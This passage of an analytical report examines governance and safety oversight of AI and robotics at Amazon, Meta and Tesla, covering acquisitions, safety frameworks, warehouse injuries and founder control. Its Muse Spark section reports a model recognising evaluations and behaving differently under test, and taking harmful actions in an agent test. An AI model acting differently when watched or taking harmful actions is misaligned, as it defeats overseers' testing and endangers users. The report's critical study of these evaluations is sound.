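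The British and European authorities agreed that Amazon could hide competitors' products. Evans (2024), an academic analysis of the case, finds the Commission convincing on that point because Amazon's site was a particularly important sales channel for robot vacuums in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The authorities disagreed about whether Amazon would have an incentive to do it. The British authority thought it would not, and that iRobot had only a modest position in the UK, according to Truth on the Market's *A European Commission Challenge to iRobot’s Acquisition Is Unjustified* (2024). In the European Commission's *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager on announcement by Amazon and iRobot*, the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, called iRobot one of the main suppliers in the European Economic Area. Both authorities could have been right about their own markets, since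 hiding competitors' products is more profitable when the favoured brand is likely to pick up the lost sales.

Investors thought the outcome was open. Amazon had cut its offer to $51.75 a share after iRobot took out an expensive loan, and Lipper Alpha Insight (2023) reported that investors expected the shares to fall to between $5 and $15 if the deal failed. They closed at $34.35 on the day of the objections. If *p* is the chance of success and the shares would otherwise fall to $15, then:

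*p* = (34.35 − 15) / (51.75 − 15) ≈ 53%

A fall to $5 would imply about 63%.

Amazon and iRobot called off their deal in January 2024, almost 18 months after signing it, and Amazon had to pay a $94 million break-up fee, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). iRobot announced that it would cut about 31% of its staff and that its chief executive, Colin Angle, would step down. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its vacuums, took it over.

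Before the Commission sent its objections, iRobot was already in serious trouble, and analysts expected its sales to fall 29% in 2023, to almost half their 2021 level. The objections did not cause that decline, but they did remove iRobot's rescuer, so critics can fairly say that the Commission's attempt to protect competition contributed to the collapse of an American robot maker.

The review also examined Amazon's market power, not the safety of its robots. The published reasons on both sides concerned rival vacuum makers, online shopping and competing smart-home systems. A merger authority would ordinarily have no grounds to block the sale of a robot maker over the risk that its robots might hurt someone. Governments can also intervene on national security grounds, as China did when it blocked SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business.

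### Covariant's founders and a licence

Covariant, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, develops AI models that help warehouse robots see and handle objects. In August 2024 Amazon announced that it was taking a non-exclusive licence to those models and hiring Covariant's founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with other researchers and engineers. Covariant would continue to serve its dozens of customers without them.

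Merger rules mostly apply when one company gains control of another or buys its assets. In 2024, American law generally required companies to notify the government of deals worth more than $119.5 million, and then to wait before closing. Hiring people doesn't count as buying assets, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either. An exclusive licence can count, because the owner gives up the right to license the technology to others. Amazon could therefore get the people and the technology immediately, whereas in the iRobot deal it had to wait for every regulator.

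According to The Washington Post, a whistleblower complained to federal regulators that Amazon had arranged the Covariant deal in this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Amazon's best answer is that, according to its public description of the deal, Covariant kept its customers, about three quarters of its employees and the right to license its models to others. Whether that is enough depends on how well Covariant can compete without its founders and on licence terms that Amazon has not published, both of which a merger review would have examined.

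Regulators can review such deals as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff, together with a licence, qualified for merger review, and then cleared the arrangement. This approach seems right, because a company whose value lies mostly in a few researchers can lose most of that value when they leave, even if it sells no shares.

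The Covariant deal has probably done more for Amazon's robots than buying iRobot would have. Amazon's job advertisement *Sr. Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)* names the three founders as leaders in its Frontier AI & Robotics team. In December 2026 Amazon announced FAR-1, a model that helps robots interpret what they see and predict what will happen next. Its name suggests that it came from the founders' team. Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots que ya funciona* (2026) reports that the model was already running on about 500 of Amazon's robots and that Amazon planned a tenfold expansion in 2027. Amazon did not say what these robots do or where they work.

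### Two purchases in one month

In March 2026 Amazon bought two robot makers. Rivr, based in Zurich, makes a four-legged robot that climbs stairs to deliver parcels. Fauna Robotics, a two-year-old company in New York, makes a small humanoid called Sprout. Bloomberg's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026) reported on March 24 that the Fauna deal had closed the week before, so the public learned of it too late to object.

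Amazon has not disclosed what it paid for Rivr or Fauna. As a listed company, iRobot had to publish the terms of Amazon's offer and ask its shareholders to approve them. Rivr and Fauna were private, and neither deal was likely to be large enough to matter to a reasonable investor in Amazon. US merger notifications are confidential, so Amazon may have filed one for either deal without the public knowing.

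Neither company seems to have brought a published safety commitment with it. Fauna did not exist when Boston Dynamics signed the 2022 pledge against arming robots, and Amazon did not sign it. *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics* (Wessling, 2026) reports that Amazon, when asked about the purchase, praised Fauna's vision of "capable, safe, and fun robots" and promised a measured approach. Amazon did not announce any test that a robot would have to pass before being sold to families.

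### How Sprout avoids hurting people

Fauna had at least published a detailed account of its robot's safety design. The robot is 1.07 metres tall and weighs 22.7 kilograms, according to *Fauna Sprout* (2026), a paper by the company's team. It costs $50,000. Fox News' *Humanoid robots are getting smaller, safer and closer* lists homes, schools, offices, shops and entertainment venues as its intended settings, but the first customers were mostly researchers and developers. They included Disney, two universities and Boston Dynamics, according to *Amazon enters the humanoid robot market, acquires Fauna Robotics* (Culverhouse, 2026).

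Fauna's engineers designed three layers of protection. The first is the body, which has a soft exterior, few places that could trap a finger, and motors that give way when someone pushes against them. Low weight matters most in a collision. At a walking speed of one metre per second, the 22.7-kilogram Sprout has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, while a 90-kilogram humanoid would have 45.

The second layer is a safety system that runs on processors separate from the main computer. It monitors the robot and its obstacle sensors and can enforce limits even if an application fails. This is important because customers program the robot themselves and will make mistakes. The third layer is the movement and navigation software, which limits how hard the robot pushes and uses cameras to steer it around people.

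Sprout's gripper can press with at most 12 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.2-kilogram object. Software sets this limit, so a later version could raise it without changing the gripper. Amazon may want to, since Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) notes that Sprout cannot lift heavy objects. A robot that could carry a full laundry basket would need stronger arms and would probably have to be heavier, so it would lose some of the protection that makes Sprout suitable for a home.

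### A second attempt at a home robot

Fauna's staff joined Amazon's Personal Robotics Group. Transport Topics' *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids* reports that the group is part of the operations division, although Amazon did not plan to use Sprout in its operations and had not decided how to market the technology to consumers. Fauna still sells Sprout to researchers and developers under its own name.

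By November 2026, CNBC had found Amazon job advertisements for work on a home robot that would operate on its own around a family, according to Enter.co's *Amazon prepara un nuevo robot doméstico tras Astro*. One advertisement, which Amazon later withdrew, described an entirely new kind of product. The advertised duties included organising repairs in person, so Amazon seems to be planning for customers as well as research. Amazon has not announced the robot's design, launch date or tasks, or confirmed that it will resemble Sprout.

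The group also includes Luca Carlone, a roboticist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and much of the team behind Astro, the wheeled home robot that Amazon introduced in 2021. Astro cost $1,450 and could patrol a house and recognise faces. Amazon sold it only by invitation, and it reached a few thousand households. A version for businesses lasted less than a year. Ken Washington, who used to run Amazon's consumer robotics, said he had proposed a two-legged robot but that senior managers did not support the idea.

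Astro does not work with Alexa+, Amazon's newer AI assistant, and some owners fear that the robot has no future. Amazon says it still supports Astro. A robot with cameras and motors needs security and safety updates for as long as people keep it, but a company that loses interest in a product has little commercial reason to provide them.

### What Amazon's safety framework covers

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The framework has three thresholds:

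- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model could help someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

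To meet the first two thresholds, a model must also help materially more than research and tools that are already public. When a competitor releases a stronger model, Amazon's must therefore help more to meet them. Google's reviewers may consider competitors' models when they decide on a release, but Amazon built the comparison into the thresholds.

If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes the final "go/no-go decision". Amazon is more specific than Google about who is told, but the senior vice president runs the team that wants to launch the model, and the list does not include the board or any outside body.

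*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), published by Amazon, reports that outside reviewers agreed the model was safe to release with its safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, content filters and continuous monitoring. Those safeguards work best when customers use the model on Amazon's computers.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a coding model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Amazon cannot monitor those copies, and their users can remove the filters. Amazon also lists safeguards that would stay with a downloaded model, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data and making the model resistant to malicious retraining. The company could argue that Ergo adds little danger because comparable models are already public, which would fit the wording of the weapons and cyberattack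 thresholds. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beats Ergo on three coding benchmarks.

Like Google's levels, Amazon's three thresholds would not cover a physically dangerous robot. Amazon defines them by the harm a model could cause if someone misused it, so a robot that accidentally fell on a child would not qualify. The framework's central promise also concerns public releases. Amazon could run FAR-1 on every robot in its warehouses without releasing it publicly, and the framework would not protect the employees who work beside them. If Amazon sold a home robot, the framework might require it to test the robot's model for knowledge of weapons and hacking, but not to test whether the robot notices a toddler on the stairs.

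Amazon also has a broader responsible-AI programme, which may well apply to robots. Product-safety law and robot standards fill some of the remaining gaps.

### Injuries in warehouses with robots

The best evidence on how Amazon's robots affect people comes from its warehouses. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal obtained internal injury records from 2016 to 2019 for 150 of them. It found that the rate of injuries leading to days off or restricted work was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots. Because robots brought the shelves to them, workers walked less, but they had to pick items much faster and repeat the same movements.

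This comparison does not isolate the effect of the robots, because warehouses that use them may also differ in size, goods and work targets. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, studied injury data that Amazon's warehouses had reported to the federal safety regulator. It found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. On those figures, robots would reduce total injuries only in a warehouse that previously had more than about 1.9 severe injuries for every non-severe one (0.77 / 0.40). Reveal's definition of a serious injury included a strained wrist that led to lighter duties, which may explain part of the disagreement.

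Amazon disputed Reveal's conclusions and said it was unusually thorough in recording injuries. It later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries than its other sites, and an 18% lower rate of injuries that caused lost time. Like Reveal's figures, these are weakened by comparing different kinds of warehouse. There is fairly good evidence that robots prevent some severe accidents. The faster pace of work they make possible plausibly also causes many smaller injuries, and Amazon's managers control that pace.

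In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had found a link between the speed of work and injuries, and that Amazon had not adopted changes the study proposed. Amazon replied that the study's analysis was flawed and that the Senate report relied on outdated documents and anecdotes. The dispute resembles the problem with internal model reviews, in that Amazon's own staff produced the warning, its managers decided whether to accept it, and outsiders learned of it only because a committee could demand documents.

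### What investors hear about jobs

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that AI and robotics were among the biggest changes of their lifetimes, and presented them as a reason for patience with long-term spending. Amazon generally describes its warehouse robots as assisting employees and taking over heavy and repetitive work.

The New York Times, citing internal documents, reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had also told the board that they hoped to avoid adding to the American workforce while sales doubled by 2033, which the newspaper said would mean more than 600,000 jobs Amazon would not need to fill. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and pointed to the 250,000 people it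 planned to hire for the holiday season.

Both accounts can be true, because Amazon can hire many seasonal workers and still need far fewer people than it would without robots. But the board had heard a forecast that ordinary shareholders learned about from a newspaper. Amazon also did not say how many jobs the FAR-1 model might affect or which tasks it would automate, as Infobae notes.

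## Meta: founder control, a changing safety policy and a humanoid acquisition

Meta's shareholders cannot replace its board unless Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, agrees, whereas Amazon's could in principle replace theirs. On October 1, 2026, Zuckerberg held 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the shares, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Nearly all his votes come from 341.2 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. His share of the vote is higher in practice because some other shareholders never vote. Class B shares carried about 66% of the votes present at Meta's annual meeting in May, according to the count it filed afterward.

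### What Zuckerberg can decide alone

Zuckerberg can elect every director and defeat any shareholder proposal. He still owes the company fiduciary duties, and governments can overrule him. In April 2026, for example, China ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the AI startup Manus, which had cost more than $2 billion.

On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they own, and trading should begin in January 2027. Meta can then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI, or use them to buy companies and pay staff, without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. Ordinary shareholders had no vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

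In return, a special committee of the board proposed that Zuckerberg's Class B shares should become ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support this, or any large share issue that weakened his control. The committee had little bargaining power because he could block every alternative that needed shareholders' approval.

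Under a separate agreement, Zuckerberg and certain people to whom he may transfer shares can at first freely sell only 20% of their Class C shares. If they sold that 20%, his stake would fall to about 12.1% of the company. Without the limit, he could have sold all his Class C shares and kept 60.6% of the votes while owning only 6.7% of the company.

The plan also suited him personally, because Californians were about to vote on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. The tax would have cost him about $11 billion, based on Geo News' estimate of his wealth. The shares he could sell immediately were worth nearly $19 billion at Meta's July market value. Meta says the plan's main purpose is to finance AI, which is credible given how much the company spends.

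Meta, then called Facebook, first tried this in 2016, when *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* proposed giving shareholders two non-voting shares for each share they owned. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before a trial. Google's similar plan survived a lawsuit after Google agreed to compensate holders if the new shares traded at too large a discount. A lawsuit can therefore constrain a founder who controls the shareholder vote, though Zuckerberg's second attempt shows that the effect may not last.

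### Spending against the market's wishes

Meta spent just over $72 billion on capital investments in 2025. It forecast nearly twice as much for 2026, mostly for data centres and chips, and raised the forecast three times.

| Date | Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | Shares after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | 115 to 135 | |
| April 29 | 125 to 145 | Down about 5% in late trading |
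| July | 130 to 145 | Down as much as 10% the next morning |
| October 21 | 135 to 145 | Up more than 4% in late trading |

The April figures come from Newsmax's *Meta Lifts Capex Forecast, Doubles Down on AI* (2026), the July figures from dpa-AFX's *Zweifel an Zuckerbergs KI-Euphorie*, and the October figures from CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

Meta's shares fell in July partly because it had missed profit expectations and given a disappointing revenue forecast, but analysts also complained about its spending. Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies objected that Meta was expanding its AI infrastructure before concrete returns were in sight. The shares were by then a third below their record of August 2025. At a company without a controlling shareholder, an activist fund might have bought a stake and campaigned for new directors, but Meta raised the low end of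 its spending forecast again.

Investors were happier in October because Muse, Meta's new AI agent app, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks. But Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion for the quarter, compared with positive $10.6 billion a year earlier.

A low share price puts some pressure on Zuckerberg. It makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. He also loses money himself, but only about 13 cents of each dollar that shareholders lose. Employees also bear some of the cost of Meta's spending on AI. Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Firm as $145bn Capex, 8,000 Job Cuts Loom* reports that Zuckerberg told staff in April that the company had to shrink because of this spending. Meta was expected to cut about 8,000 jobs,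 a tenth of its workforce.

### Assured Robot Intelligence

Meta formed a robotics group, Meta Robotics Studio, in 2025 and hired Marc Whitten, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, to lead its work on robots. On May 1, 2026, two days after the April forecast, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a San Diego startup founded by Xiaolong Wang, Xuxin Cheng and Lerrel Pinto that develops AI models for robots. Pinto had also co-founded Fauna Robotics but left before Amazon bought it.

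A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the purchase had closed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). The team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's leading models, and works closely with the robotics group. Meta said it wanted the team's expertise in controlling a humanoid's whole body.

Meta never disclosed what it paid for Assured Robot Intelligence. Outsiders also had little idea what it had bought, since the startup's website was a single page that did not describe its software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026). Like Amazon when it bought Fauna, Meta announced no safety test for the technology.

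Meta hopes to supply other robot makers. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, said in 2025 that software was the bottleneck in robotics and that Meta aimed to license its own software, much as Google does with the Android phone system (Engadget's *Meta acquires robotics AI startup*). It would start with software for a dexterous hand. Outlook Business reports that Meta also intends to offer sensors and other core systems to the industry.

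Meta also developed a humanoid prototype called Max with Fourier, a company in Shanghai, according to The Information's October 2026 article *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*. Max is about five feet tall and weighs around 48 kilograms, more than twice the weight of Fauna's Sprout. People familiar with the work said Meta was developing robots for homes. A Meta spokesperson said the collaboration was for internal research and that Meta did not plan to sell these units. Both statements can be true, because Meta could sell a later design. It might need a different manufacturer, since American regulators barred imports of new Chinese humanoid models in July 2026, with limited exceptions for testing and development.

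### Who answers for a robot that others build

Suppose a robot maker licenses Meta's software to control a robotic hand, and the hand crushes a child's finger. The maker chose the motors and their maximum force, and Meta trained the model that made the hand close. The maker would probably face the first claim because it sold the finished product, but Meta could also be liable if its software was defective. Meta would know which situations cause its model to make mistakes, the maker would know how much damage the hand could do, and each would need the other's information.

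A licence could settle much of this in advance by requiring a separate force limiter, accident reports and a way for Meta to disable a faulty version. Meta has not published such terms. NDTV's *Zuckerberg Wants To Give AI A Body. Meet Meta's New Humanoid Robot* lists the requirements Meta reportedly gave Fourier, which were mostly about communication. Max had to recognise a voice from five metres away, keep eye contact, and signal whether it was listening or uncertain. These abilities could prevent some accidents, but they do not limit the force of the robot's arms.

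Meta's safety framework mentions robots once. Meta has to publish a new safety report if it gives a released model a new ability, such as "robotics control", that materially increases the model's abilities in the areas the framework covers. Those areas are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rule could apply if a robot could carry out laboratory steps that a would-be attacker lacked the skill to do. It would not require Meta to test for ordinary physical hazards, such as a robot crushing someone's fingers.

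### From "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta (2025) published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The company starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an automated hack of a well-protected corporation. It then works out threat scenarios, the steps that could lead to those outcomes, and tests whether a model has the abilities those steps require. The list of outcomes does not become obsolete when a new kind of model appears, but experts have to judge how much a model contributes to a disaster that has never happened.

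In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| High risk | The model gives significant help with a threat scenario but does not enable it | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Response to high risk | Do not release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
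| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Continue only if the risk is acceptable |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

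The new version is stricter in several ways. Under the old one, Meta counted only outcomes that were impossible with "existing tools and resources", which could have included a competitor's model. Meta now uses what would be possible without general-purpose AI as the baseline, so it can no longer discount a danger because a competitor's model already poses it. Amazon's thresholds do allow this. Meta also promises a safety report with each frontier release and a published specification of how its models should behave.

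Meta's policy on critical risk has become less clear. The company used to promise to pause development while it investigated, and to restrict access to a small number of experts. In the new framework's table, the heading for this risk level is "Develop with Mitigations". The text below the table still requires Meta to finish its assessments and validate its safeguards before development continues, which amounts to a pause. But an employee who wants to halt a training run can no longer point to the words "stop development" and has to argue about what risk is acceptable.

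The change in who decides makes responsibility clearer at Meta than at Google, because an outsider can tell which two people to hold responsible. However, the director works under the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whose job is also to build the models. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg recruited Wang in 2025 through a $14.3 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI, after the poor reception of Meta's Llama 4 models. Meta is still developing a procedure for employees to complain confidentially if they think it is breaking the framework, but their complaints will go to the same two officials as well as to an internal compliance team. The board has only a general duty to oversee product and regulatory compliance.

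### Muse Spark

Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, a model it launched on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, concludes that without safeguards the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk. Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse, then judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Before the full launch, Meta had done a preliminary assessment and then tried early versions on a small percentage of users. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that kind of assessment beforehand.

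Meta's assistant refused or safely answered 98% of requests on a biological-weapons benchmark, above the 80% that the framework gives as an example of an acceptable score. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%. But Meta tested its own finished product against competitors' models without the protections that their apps add, so the comparison favors Meta.

The tests for loss of control were harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Meta found that detecting a test affected Muse Spark's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. In another test, which gives models working as agents the chance to do harm, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7%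 of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta still released Muse Spark, partly because Meta's assistant did not yet let the model act that independently.

That reason no longer applied three months later. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, covers a version that outside developers can connect to their own tools. Harmful actions in the agent test fell to 1.1%. The model had also become much better at hacking, solving 92.9% of a standard set of challenges at the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out that the model would pose a high cyber risk without safeguards.

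Meta's trigger for a closer look at cyber risk is sensitive. It gives a model ten attempts at each simple challenge, and needs harder tests if the model solves at least 75% of any category. If each attempt at a challenge succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of ten works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%, so a model that usually fails can still reach the threshold. Until Meta finishes the harder tests, it rates such a model as high risk and does not release it in that form. The final rating depends more on judgement, including whether a successful attack would plausibly cause "significant financial loss".

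### The end of open release as the default

Meta built its reputation in AI on Llama, a series of models whose weights anyone could download. In the 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. It dropped that sentence in 2026, though the new framework still allows open releases. Meta launched Muse Spark only inside its own assistant.

In a public letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On an earnings call that month, he said that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

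The safety argument is sound for a model like Muse Spark. As with Amazon's Ergo, the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies, and Meta's tests assumed that attackers could not retrain the model. But the commercial argument probably mattered at least as much. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open release by arguing that Meta, unlike its competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models. Meta now sells such access and expects its AI businesses to add revenue from 2027. Researchers can no longer inspect Meta's best model themselves, so they depend more on the company's safety reports.

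### Automated reviews and the chatbot rules

Most Meta products are nowhere near a frontier threshold and go through an ordinary risk review, which covers issues including privacy and harm to children. In May 2025 the US public broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Previously, staff reviewers generally had to approve a change before it reached users.

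Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. That would be reasonable, since thousands of minor updates do not need committee review. But NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The effectiveness of the process depends heavily on who classifies a product as low risk, because a team under pressure to launch has a reason to describe its product as routine, and software that relies on the team's answers may not detect the misclassification.

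Human review had failed too. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help someone argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

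Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. This reply is hard to accept in full, because several departments had approved the document, which made it the policy in practice. Someone with the authority to object could have caught the problem without a new test, by reading the page and refusing to sign, but apparently no one did before Reuters asked.

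### What the privacy settlement means for a suit over AI

The oversight claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025 and ended after one day of testimony. It concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. Investors alleged that the board had failed to stop repeated privacy violations and had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, $5 billion to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

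The parties settled for $190 million, an amount that stayed secret until November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that insurers would pay the money to Meta. Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more closely, make it harder to punish employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct on directors' conflicts of interest. A Delaware court approved the settlement in April 2026, eight years after the first complaint.

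The $190 million settlement was less than 3% of the $7 billion or more that investors had originally sought, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). It equals about half a day of Meta's capital spending in 2026. Because insurers paid, the settlement gives directors little financial reason to behave differently. The prospect of testifying may have been a stronger reason, since Zuckerberg was due to appear as a witness but never had to.

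The case shows that an oversight claim can reach trial at a company whose founder controls the vote, but the investors had unusually strong evidence. Facebook had promised the FTC in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data, and the FTC found that the company had broken the promise. An investor suing over AI would probably need evidence of a similar violation, such as a breach of a safety statute or of a regulator's order. The chatbot rules would help show that employees had approved something harmful, but the investor would also have to show that directors had ignored warnings or had no system for receiving them.

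Meta's framework could help either side in such a case. If directors regularly read the safety reports and asked questions, they would have a record like the one that helped Boeing's directors get the second suit against them dismissed in 2026. If the reports reached the chief AI officer but not the board, investors could compare Meta with Blue Bell, where managers knew about the listeria but the board did not.

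Lawsuits by governments may worry Meta's directors more. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled residents about how it shared their data and enforced its content policies. If the penalty survives any appeal, Meta will owe more than 130 times what the insurers paid in the shareholders' case.

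## Tesla and SpaceX: one controlling shareholder, humanoid robots and a frontier AI lab

Elon Musk runs two listed companies but controls only one outright. At SpaceX, which makes rockets and owns the AI developer xAI, he has 85.1% of the votes, more than Zuckerberg has at Meta. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Each Tesla share carries one vote, and Musk had roughly 15% of the shares when shareholders met in November 2025. The other shareholders could have outvoted him, but they approved a pay award that could raise his share of the votes to almost 29%. A year later the two companies were discussing a merger.

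### A pay award with a robot target

The award consists of 423.7 million shares, about 12% of Tesla, divided into twelve equal blocks. Musk earns a block each time Tesla meets both a market-value target and an operating target (Fortune, 2025). The market-value targets run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The operating targets, none of which concerns safety, are 20 million vehicles, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, one million robots, one million robotaxis and eight targets for annual earnings (Meridian Compensation Partners, *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award*, 2025).

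Musk can meet the targets in any order, so a million robots could earn him the first block. Tesla was worth $1.62 trillion on December 4, 2026 (*Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung*, 2026), and its value would also have to average about 23% more than that for six months.

The robot target is easier to meet than it sounds. The million robots are a total for ten years, whereas Musk has talked of making a million every year. Tesla also defines a "bot" as any mobile product that uses AI, other than its vehicles, so a small wheeled machine would presumably count. If "delivered" included robots that Tesla used in its own factories, the company could reach a million without selling any to outside customers. Musk expects to mass-produce a useful robot from about the end of 2027. Tesla would then need to average about 125,000 a year until the award ends in September 2035, which is an eighth of the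 planned capacity of its first production line.

Musk might not have to meet the robot target. From September 2028, the directors without a personal interest in the award can waive an operating target if an outside event has badly damaged Tesla's chances with robots, robotaxis or driving software. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) calculates that Musk could earn at least three blocks through such waivers without meeting any operating targets. A safety regulator's ban on Optimus might qualify as such an event. The possibility of a waiver would give Musk less reason to fight the ban, but it would leave a decision worth billions of dollars to directors whose independence is in dispute.

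Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, said Tesla's directors "are not independent decision makers" (Ewing, 2025, *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote*). The board includes Musk's brother and several long-standing friends. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, calls it "very independent". In an interview that Tesla filed with the SEC, she also defended the award, saying Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals", but the waiver means he might receive something without meeting them.

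Glass Lewis and its competitor Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) both advised shareholders to vote against the award, but more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour. Nasdaq's rules required the vote and allowed Musk to take part. His own shares did not decide the result. If about 2.45 billion votes were cast, as on another proposal that day, and Musk cast 0.5 billion of them in favour, support among the other shareholders was about:

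(0.75 × 2.45 − 0.50) / (2.45 − 0.50) ≈ 69%

### The "robot army" argument

Musk wanted votes more than money. On an earnings call in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army", and said he would not be comfortable building it without a strong influence over Tesla. Meridian Compensation Partners reports that he wanted at least 25% of the votes and had suggested he might pursue other interests if he didn't get them.

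The award lets Musk vote each block of shares as soon as he earns it, years before the shares are his to keep. By Glass Lewis's figures, the full award would raise his share of the votes from 18.1% to 28.8%, or about 0.9 percentage points a block. The starting figure includes his 2018 pay award, which the Delaware Supreme Court restored in December 2025. He would need eight blocks to pass 25%, and the eighth requires a market value of $5.5 trillion. Tesla might therefore have a very large number of robots in use well before he had the influence he asked for.

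Musk's worry has some merit, because whoever controls a company with millions of connected robots can change the software in all of them, and a hostile buyer might be less careful than he is. But the power to dismiss a chief executive also protects everyone else if that executive misuses the robots. Musk's argument depends on his being the safer person to be in charge, and the award includes no test of whether he is.

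He was also already hard to dislodge. Some changes to Tesla's rules need the approval of two thirds of all shares. In December 2026, only 73.6% of shares voted in the election of directors. If Musk's shares made up 18 percentage points of that, everyone else's made up about 56, well short of two thirds. In 2025, shareholders went against the board's advice and backed a proposal to elect every director annually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. At the next annual meeting, the three directors up for election still received three-year terms.

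### Optimus at the end of 2026

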